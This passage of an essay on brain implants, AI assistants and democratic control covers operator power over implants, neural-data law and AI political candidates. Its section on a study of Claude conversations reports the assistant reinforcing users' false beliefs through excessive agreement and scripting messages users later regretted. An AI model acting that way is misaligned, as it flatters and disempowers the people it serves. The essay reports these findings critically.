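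A legislator with this implant could speak in the debate on the hospital bill, but she would be wise to confirm her vote some other way. The implant might also be difficult to use in the chamber, since Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, found that hearing speech can falsely activate a brain-computer interface.

*Consent in flux* describes interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine users of brain-computer interfaces, who tended to blame themselves for errors. After a wrong command, one user "got cross with myself" for not concentrating. If a faulty update had caused the error, this user would have been blaming themselves for the operator's mistake.

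### Whose words Bradford Smith posts

Harrell knows what he was trying to say, so he can tell whether the software got it right. A user loses that check when a machine also composes the sentence. In 2025 Bradford Smith, who has ALS and was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, invited users of Elon Musk's platform X to ask him anything. "I am typing this with my brain," he wrote. But Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith had asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to write full answers for him. Smith later said that AI had drafted the replies but that he was responsible for their content. On another occasion, when a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked an AI system's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots and passed it on in a clone of his old voice.

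Grok wrote the answers and Smith took responsibility for them. People usually consider that enough to make words a politician's own. A senator who reads out a speechwriter's work cannot disown it later. Like the senator, Smith could refuse a draft he disliked.

A speechwriter, however, works for the senator, who can hire another one. Musk controlled the company that made Smith's implant, the company that made his chatbot and the platform where his answers appeared. There is no evidence that Musk used this position to influence what Smith posted. If Grok's drafts had been slanted, though, Smith's approval would have been weak protection, because people in the writing experiments adopted their assistants' opinions without noticing.

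In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a US congresswoman with a brain disease that had damaged her speech, addressed the House using an AI clone of her former voice. The software spoke Wexton's own words, but a legislator who could only type slowly would have the same reason as Smith to let a chatbot write the words too. The neurologist Eran Klein, whom Tangermann quotes, describes this use of a chatbot as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

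### Losing a device that felt like part of oneself

In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six people with severe epilepsy who had tried an implant that predicted seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, an algorithm fitted to each patient checked for warning signs, and a hand-held unit showed the result. One woman, Patient 6, said the device had been "like an alien at first" but that later "it was me, it became me". She felt more confident and better able to make decisions.

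By contrast, another woman, Patient 3, felt that she had no control over what she was going to do because the unit was "always beeping and always red". She became depressed. Six interviews are too few to establish how common either reaction is, and Gilbert and colleagues add that patients' accounts do not show whether they judged their own abilities accurately.

Patient 6 was almost certainly Rita Leggett, an Australian who later spoke publicly about the trial. She had had epilepsy since she was three and was "barely going out of the house", according to the ethicist Frederic Gilbert, quoted in the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* recounts that her first warning came at the hairdresser and gave her time to get home and into bed.

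The manufacturer then went bankrupt, and in 2013 Leggett had to have the device removed against her wishes. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, explain that trial sponsors have no legal duty to maintain implants after a trial unless the trial agreement requires it, which it usually does not. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, calls for continued access to treatments shown to help in a trial, but Leggett still lost her device. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which draws on interviews with one participant over six years, reports lasting trauma after the removal. Cassinadri and Ienca argue that the removal violated her right to control her own mind, whether the device was part of that mind or only supported it.

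Leggett's case is strong evidence that questions of control remain meaningful after a merger. She felt no boundary between herself and the device, yet it worked only as long as a company maintained it. When the company failed, she lost what she considered part of herself and had no say. The device was much simpler than an AI system that could share her goals, since it only warned her about seizures and left her to decide what to do. But losing a closer connection would presumably be even harder.

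Companies have also abandoned implants they had already sold. Second Sight's retinal implant gave blind people limited artificial vision. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that the company had stopped supporting the technology, leaving more than 350 recipients without dependable repairs. If the equipment broke, they could lose that vision permanently.

### One and a half million conversations with Claude

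Most people who are coupled to AI just use a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report that ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users and that even members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use chatbots for speeches. Sharma and McCain, then at Anthropic, and two outside researchers carried out the first large study of whether chatbot use weakens people's control over their own beliefs and choices.

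They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. An assistant could disempower the legislator in each of these ways, by giving her a false ambulance time, pressing her to put savings before access to care, or writing her a speech that misstated her position. Losing a skill or deferring to an expert does not count by itself.

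People's deepest values are seldom clear from a chat log, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which they graded as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, they rated a conversation's potential to distort beliefs as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot, and its potential to distort actions as severe if the user handed over decisions in many areas of life.

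The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one graded the rest. The researchers then studied summaries of similar conversations instead of users' own words. In tests, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since a grade of "moderate" would count as agreeing with "severe".

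| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
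| Signs that a user's value judgements had actually been distorted | None |

Severe cases were rare, though a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, the largest category. A legislator's questions would probably fall under society and culture more often than the average user's.

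Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by inventing facts, which was rare. It distorted their actions mostly by writing ready-made scripts, especially for messages to partners and relatives. Users asked what to say, sent the answer word for word and came back for the next one. Some regretted it afterwards and told Claude "it wasn't me". The legislator could answer a difficult letter from a rural mayor the same way, and the mayor would take the reply as the legislator's considered view.

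Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were clearly lower only when users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. A legislator's satisfaction with her AI assistant is therefore poor evidence that she is still in charge.

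These ratings also matter because companies use people's preferences to train AI models. An operator that rewarded its model for pleasing users could unintentionally make it more disempowering. However, the researchers tested a Claude-style preference model, the kind used in training, and found that it did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering answers. Disempowering conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or different people had begun to leave ratings.

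Logs of single conversations do not show what users did next, and somebody who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to mention it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low. A legislator's dependence could also go unnoticed in these logs if it built up over hundreds of conversations, each of which looked like an ordinary request to summarise a bill.

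A political slant might be harder still to find this way. Claude models graded the conversations, so if they shared a slant with the model that wrote the answers, they might grade slanted summaries as accurate. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering results about its product, and the researchers released their prompts so that others could repeat the work. But outsiders would need Anthropic's permission to repeat it on Claude's logs, so the operator controls both the system and most of the evidence about how it affects people.

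### Who can change, restrict, price or end the connection

The user is rarely the only person who decides how a coupled system works.

| Device or system | Who can update it | Who can restrict its use | Who sets the price | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's speech implant | The UC Davis researchers | The researchers and US regulators | Nobody yet, as it is not for sale | Harrell, the researchers or regulators |
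| Neuralink's implant | Neuralink | Neuralink and regulators | Nobody yet, as it is not for sale | The recipient, Neuralink or regulators |
| Second Sight's retinal implant | Second Sight, until it withdrew support | Second Sight and regulators | Second Sight | The recipient, or in practice the company by not repairing it |
| A personal Claude or ChatGPT account | Anthropic or OpenAI | The same company | The same company | The user or the company |
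| Copilot in the US House | Microsoft | Microsoft and the House | Microsoft, in its contract with the House | Microsoft or the House |
| An open AI model on the user's own computer | The user | Mostly the user | Nobody, apart from the cost of computing | The user |

Harrell's records show how much these powers can matter. At first he could use his implant only when a research assistant was present, in two to four sessions a week, and averaged 3.7 hours a day. After regulators allowed his carers to connect it, his average rose to 9.5 hours. The researchers' updates also made his accuracy vary. Harrell himself can turn on a "privacy mode" that stops the system from recording his data, but he needs his carers to attach the equipment, which takes about 20 minutes each day.

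The legislator would be most independent with an open model, one whose files she can download and run herself. No company could change it or cancel her account. But she would need somebody to maintain it, and that person would be its operator. The best open models are also some months behind the leading commercial ones, so she might have to choose between a more capable assistant and one that only she controls. An implant would reduce her choice further, because replacing it would require surgery, while she can change chatbots in an afternoon.

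### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Guido Girardi, who had promoted the amendment as a senator, brought the first important case. He had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that reads brain signals through the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The case concerned information that a company had taken from a person's brain, so the court did not have to decide whether a company may alter or switch off something that a person relies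 on to think or speak.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees. The recommendation does not bind governments, so a user could not rely on it alone to sue a company.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. At the state level, Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's taking effect in July 2026. Most such laws add neural data to an existing list of sensitive information, an approach that the law professor Daniel Solove considers insufficient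 in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026).

Companies, lawmakers and unions in California are trying to shape the rules on brain data, including its use by employers, according to Johnson (2026) in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*. Law360 reports in *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* that the state's governor has vetoed a general ban on selling and sharing sensitive personal information, calling it "a step too far".

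Privacy laws address a real danger. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes how researchers working with four implant users decoded some of their private inner speech while they counted or recalled sequences. The researchers also found reliable ways to prevent a speech implant from decoding inner speech by accident. A legislator with an implant would want that protection while silently counting the colleagues who might rebel against their party.

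California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from nonneural information. If a company used a chatbot to infer from a legislator's questions that she was about to vote against her party, the inference would not be neural data, even if it was more accurate than a brain scan. Ordinary privacy law might still cover it.

None of these neural-data laws gives users a general right to stop an operator from changing or ending a system they depend on. Other laws come a little closer. In the United States, the maker of an approved high-risk implant needs the FDA's permission for changes that affect the device's safety or effectiveness, though the FDA can approve a plan for software changes in advance. This requirement might stop a dangerous update, but it would not stop a safe one that the user disliked or keep a bankrupt company in business.

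European consumer law is more directly useful. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company that makes more than routine changes to its product must have a valid reason that its contract allows, and must tell customers clearly. If a change leaves them noticeably worse off, they can usually cancel without charge, unless the company lets them keep the old version. Keeping it could matter a great deal to someone who has built her working habits around it. But the directive does not protect people acting in a professional capacity, so it would probably not cover a legislator using an assistant for parliamentary work. Cancelling would also be little help to someone who could not speak without the system.

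Legislators have long needed protection from people who could keep them from voting. The US Constitution, for instance, shields members of Congress from arrest in civil cases, which once included arrest for debt, while they attend a session or travel to and from it. Without such protection, someone who could detain a few opponents might decide a close vote. A company that operates implants could achieve much the same without detaining anyone. If a legislator spoke through an implant and the company suspended her account on the morning of a debate on closing hospitals, she could sit in the chamber but not take part. She might eventually win damages, but the hospitals could have closed by then.

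A parliament that bought such systems for its members could insist on a version that did not change during a session and a copy that its own staff could run if the company failed. A member who bought her own would probably have to accept the company's standard terms.

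## AI candidates and officials, and what voters say about them

Election officials have had to decide whether a chatbot may run for office, though nobody has yet had to decide whether a legislator who merges with an AI system may keep her seat. Several campaigns and governments have announced an AI candidate, party leader or minister. In each case, a person legally held the position or would have had to hold it.

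The idea of AI candidates and officials is older than ChatGPT. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the research organisation AlgorithmWatch lists earlier attempts and calls the list "a chronology of failure".

| Year | AI system | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Alisa, a Russian voice assistant | A YouTuber started a petition to put it on the presidential ballot, but apparently never submitted a candidacy |
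| 2018 | SAM, a chatbot from New Zealand | Its makers did not rule out an election campaign, but the project went quiet within months |
| 2023 | Polis, software that sorts public opinions | Andrew Gray, a lawyer who promised to follow its results, won 99 of about 36,000 votes in northern England |
| 2023 | Ion, an adviser to Romania's government | The prime minister's live conversation with it turned out to be staged, and its website later stopped working |

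In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI guide policy. He finished third with about 4,000 votes, roughly 9 per cent, which is probably the best result for a candidate of this kind.

### VIC in Cheyenne

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised that a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions. VIC, a version of ChatGPT, would read the papers for each council meeting and choose how to act, while Miller would sign documents and appear in person. He wanted to be its "humble meat avatar", according to Denver7. When the station asked about oversight, VIC proposed regular audits and a community committee to review its decisions.

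Neither safeguard would have bound OpenAI, which could change or withdraw the model. That June, OpenAI told reporters that VIC broke its rules against political campaigning and that it had taken action, but Miller kept campaigning. If he had won and kept his promise, the San Francisco company could have shut off the system making decisions for Cheyenne.

Officials disagreed about who was running. Wyoming's Secretary of State, Chuck Gray, asked the city to reject the application because a candidate must be a "qualified elector". He said this means a real person, in an email to the Wyoming Tribune Eagle quoted in the Powell Tribune. Cheyenne's city clerk, Kristina Jones, disagreed and accepted the application (Wolfson, 2024, *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK*). Gray was right that a chatbot could not stand, but no chatbot had applied. Miller said that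 he was the one running, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions*.

The county clerk, Debra Lee, then settled the matter under Wyoming's naming rule, which lets candidates appear on the ballot under the name by which people generally know them. The Laramie County Clerk (2024) stated that people did not generally know Miller as VIC, so the ballot would list Victor Miller, and that no AI candidate was running in the county. Miller replied that he would make VIC stand for "VICTOR MILLER", according to Cowboy State Daily's *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won’t Be On Ballot* (2024). He won 327 of about 11,500 votes, by Kayser-Bril's count. Wyoming Public Media's *Candidate behind 'AI for mayor' loses the primary* (2024) reported that the sitting mayor won more than 6,000.

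Miller tried again in 2026, this time for the US Senate as a Republican. Gray's office asked him to resubmit his application under a proper ballot name and to confirm that he was a qualified elector and not an AI bot. He never did, and the office rejected the application, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026). Miller sued, but on 29 May a federal court refused emergency relief, finding that he was unlikely to win and had suffered no irreparable harm, Sheridan Media reported. He then amended his complaint, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026).

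Part of that complaint could matter to people with implants. Miller argued that no other candidate in Wyoming had needed to provide "a separate written confirmation of personhood", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (2026). The way he applied had given officials reason to ask. But if they could ask anyone they suspected of being too close to a machine, they might ask a legislator who spoke through an implant and not a rival who read out speeches written by ChatGPT. Either politician could answer with a birth certificate, but it wouldn't show who determined their votes.

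### AI Steve in Brighton

British businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024 under the name AI Steve. Residents could talk to an online avatar at any hour. It would turn their concerns into draft policies, local volunteers would score the drafts, and Endacott would support those that most volunteers approved. He said in his statement on Democracy Club's *AI Steve* page that he would "physically" attend Parliament and vote guided by this feedback.

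The same statement gives two reasons to doubt that the residents would have been in charge. Endacott had written many of the initial policy ideas himself, and he had moved to Rochdale, in the north of England, which left him little time to talk to people in Brighton. He also chaired Neural Voice, the company behind the avatar, so he had influence over the system that was supposed to direct him. A resident who suspected that the system had misreported local opinion would have had to raise this with Endacott, who stood to benefit from the misreporting.

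Britain's election watchdog had to clarify during the campaign that Endacott, not the avatar, would become the member of Parliament if elected, according to NDTV's *UK Says No To AI. Virtual Candidate Finishes Last In Polls* (2024). British rules were more relaxed than Wyoming's about the name. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* lists the candidate as "AI, Steve", with AI in the place of a surname. He won 179 of 52,363 votes and came last of eight candidates, 78 votes behind the Monster Raving Loony Party.

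These results are weak evidence about what voters think of AI in government. Independent candidates without a local following usually do badly in Britain, and nobody knows how many votes Endacott would have won with the same policies and no avatar.

### Parties with an AI leader

The artist collective Computer Lars and the foundation MindFuture started Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its head. Its makers trained it on the programmes of Danish fringe parties since 1970, and hoped to represent people who do not vote. The party proposed a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average Danish wage. It collected only a handful of the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed to enter the general election that November. If it had qualified, its candidates would have been people, since Danish law requires members of parliament to be eligible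 voters. Once elected, they would have decided whether to keep obeying Leader Lars.

Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who leads the Japanese party Path to Rebirth, announced in September 2025 that an AI system would lead the party and that he would assist it. He had succeeded Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who founded the party that January and stepped down after it won no seats in the summer elections for the Tokyo assembly and the upper house of parliament. The system was to decide matters such as how to share out the party's resources, much as a party treasurer does, but would not tell members what political positions to take. Parties can choose their leaders more freely than countries can choose ministers, so an AI system may gain formal authority more easily in a party, but the leader of a party without seats has little political power.

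Voters have given more support to Team Mirai, another new Japanese party, whose politicians use AI without claiming to obey it. Its founder, the engineer Takahiro Anno, won a seat in the upper house in July 2025, and the party won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the party as an example of politicians who build AI tools to engage with voters. Anno and his colleagues can reject the tools' suggestions and can be voted out.

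### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella in September 2025 as the world's first AI minister. It had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. According to Firstpost, Rama promised that ministries would hand Diella the power to award public contracts "step-by-step" and that this would end corruption in tenders.

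Diella has never legally been a minister. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains, and the president's decree did not appoint Diella. The Albanian Government's list of ministers instead names Rama as responsible for a "virtual Ministry of Artificial Intelligence". The opposition Democratic Party objected even to that arrangement and announced that it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi.

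Diella's avatar told parliament to "judge me not by my origin, but by my function". At the time, Diella's function was still to answer questions. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW in October that Diella was "just a chatbot". Four months later, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) found no public evidence that it had begun to make decisions. By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026).

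AKSHI, a state agency, controls Diella, which it developed with help from Microsoft. The agency is under the prime minister's authority, according to the Tirana Times. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the director and deputy director but had indicted nobody by August. The suspect contracts did not include Diella's development. The investigation was still under way on Diella's first anniversary, which ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) called ironic.

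Kayser-Bril thinks the real danger would begin if Diella actually received the promised powers. Officials who rig a tender today leave witnesses and paperwork. If a system that outsiders cannot inspect chose the winners, somebody could alter the code or the training data to favour a company and leave no trace. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would answer this concern if the auditors were independent of Rama and could see every version of the system.

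The actor Anila Bisha has even less control over Diella, the minister that has her face and voice. According to her court filing, she agreed in December 2024 to lend them to the website's assistant for a year, and nobody told her that it would become a minister. She told Shehu that she had worried about what Diella would say in parliament. People greet her in the street as "Minister Diella". She sued for €1 million, and the government says the claim has no basis.

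In October 2025 Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for each of the Socialist members of parliament. The assistants would record debates, brief members who had missed them and suggest replies to opponents. Rama hoped to have them working by the end of 2026. They could matter more than the minister, because the Socialists hold 83 of the 140 seats. An agency under the prime minister would be briefing a majority of the legislature that is supposed to hold him to account, and a slant in those briefings could sway a bloc of votes even if no AI system held office.

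Rama, who is the person accountable for Diella, has since described it more modestly. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports.

### Influence without a title

AI systems that hold no office already affect public decisions. Schneier and Sanders describe an American programme that pays companies to use AI to review requests for treatment under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and rewards them for rejecting wasteful ones. A licensed clinician must make any final decision to refuse treatment. But if the software picks out which requests look wasteful and the clinician has a few minutes for each, the software may determine more outcomes than Diella ever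 has as a minister. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people are "being governed *with* AI", and do not expect AI to govern fully by itself any time soon.

A case from the 2026 US midterms shows a similar gap between title and role. *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) describes a group in New Hampshire that set out to use AI to promote third-party candidates in Senate races and draw votes away from Republicans. A super PAC may spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Federal law requires it to have a treasurer who answers for its accounts, so investigators would have a person to contact even if software produced much of the strategy.

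### What eligibility rules check

Eligibility rules keep AI systems out of office mostly through requirements about birth, residence and citizenship, which lawmakers wrote without software in mind. A member of Britain's Parliament must be at least 18 and a British, Irish or eligible Commonwealth citizen. A US senator must be at least 30, have been a citizen for nine years and live in the state. VIC was not a citizen of any country and would not have reached the Senate's minimum age until the 2050s. To let an AI system stand for office, a country would have to change these rules or give the system some form of citizenship.

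The same rules allow a human candidate to run on a promise to follow an AI system, because they set requirements such as citizenship and age and don't restrict how she makes decisions. Voters can already elect people who do as their party, church or spouse tells them. If the legislator pledged to vote on the hospital bill exactly as her AI system recommends, she would still qualify for the ballot.

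A candidate's pledge to follow an AI system has no legal force once she wins. Germany's constitution makes members of parliament subject only to their conscience, and France's declares any binding mandate void. Courts in Britain and the United States would not order a member to vote as she had promised either. She is therefore free to ignore the system at any point in her term. People who voted for Miller because they trusted VIC more than him would still have had to trust him to follow it.

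A parliament could try to ban pledges to follow an AI system, but it would have to define how much reliance is too much. The ban might catch a member who announced the practice and miss one who quietly copied every recommendation. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that states cannot add to the Constitution's qualifications for members of Congress, so Wyoming, for example, could not make independent judgment a qualification for its senators.

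A joint mind would also meet the eligibility rules, because the legislator's name, date of birth, citizenship and address would be the same after merger. The clerk who turned away VIC would have no reason to turn her away, even if the AI part determined most of her votes. Present law would thus admit an AI system as part of a person, although it would exclude one that stood for office openly. An upload would be a harder case, since a court might doubt that a computer program was the citizen on the register.

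### What people say about AI in government

Polls give very different pictures of how many people would like AI systems to govern.

| Survey | What it asked about | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Letting AI make important decisions about running the country | About 2,500 people in eight European countries | 25% in favour |
| IE University, 2021 | Cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI with access to people's data | 2,769 people in 11 countries, including the US and China | 51% of Europeans in favour |
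| Rutgers University, late 2024 | Trust in various institutions to act in the public interest | About 4,800 US adults | 47% trusted AI and 42% trusted Congress |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | What role AI should play in decisions about how to govern the country | 5,023 US adults | About 60% said none at all |
| Heartland Institute and Rasmussen, autumn 2025 | Giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy | About 1,500 likely US voters under 40 | About 41% in favour |

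The two IE University surveys used different questions in different sets of countries, so the apparent doubling of support among Europeans in two years may not reflect a change in opinion. The later question combined having fewer politicians with using more AI. Someone who thought members of parliament did little work could say yes without caring what replaced them. National politics also mattered. About two thirds of Spaniards liked the idea, while about two thirds of Britons did not.

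The two American polls from 2025 look contradictory too. Heartland and Rasmussen asked only younger voters, who tend to use AI more, whether they supported or opposed a proposal. Pew let people choose between a big role for AI, a small one and none. Surprisingly many chose none, even though that would rule out the chatbot summaries that members of Congress already read. Some of them were probably thinking of who makes the final decision rather than who prepares it.

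People who trust AI more than Congress may still not want AI to govern them. Americans have distrusted Congress for decades, so they can trust AI more than Congress without trusting it much. The Rutgers poll also had no question that made respondents choose between the two.

The same caution applies to the Global Dialogues of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that seeks public input on AI. It regularly surveys about a thousand people online in some 70 countries. In the 2025 rounds, participants tended to say that they trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives to act in their interest. They also trusted the chatbots more than the companies that make them. This second result is odd, because a company trains its chatbot how to act and can quickly change it. People who would rather rely on a chatbot than on a politician may not realise that they would be relying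 on its operator. With a small online sample from each country, about 15 people on average, the Dialogues cannot show what any one nation thinks, but they suggest that the pattern is not limited to America.

An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, published in 2020, is closer to a test of how voters view people and AI systems governing together. They had 572 people in Germany judge different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Participants considered the process and its results about as legitimate when politicians and an AI system decided jointly as when politicians decided alone, although they thought citizens had more say when politicians decided alone. They tended to reject decisions by an AI system on its own. People may therefore accept a good deal of AI in government as long as somebody they elected is still involved, and they might care less than they should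 about whether that person could overrule the system.

### What people say about brain implants

Americans are wary of brain implants for healthy people. In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 US adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13 per cent thought their widespread use would be good for society, 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. About one in five would want such an implant themselves. But 77 per cent favoured using implants to help paralysed people move.

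Both questions concern a chip in the brain, so the gap between 13 and 77 per cent comes mainly from the chip's purpose. Voters might therefore welcome a legislator whose implant let her speak after an illness and distrust one who had bought the same device to read bills faster. They might also change their minds as the technology spreads. In 2016, about a third of Americans told Pew they would want an implant that improved concentration. That is more than in 2021, but the implant was described differently and few people had yet heard of Neuralink.

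None of these surveys covers whether people would vote for someone who had merged with an AI system, and no major poll appears to. The existing results can't be combined to find out, because a person can dislike implants, distrust Congress and still like the local candidate. A useful survey would describe the same legislator to everyone but vary how closely she is tied to an AI system and who controls it. Some respondents would read that she consults the system about the hospital bill, others that it is connected to her brain, and others that she can no longer tell its thoughts from her own. Within each group, half would read that she controls the system and half that a company can update it without asking her. If control affected more votes than closeness did, voters would care more about who else could influence her mind than about how far she had merged with the system.
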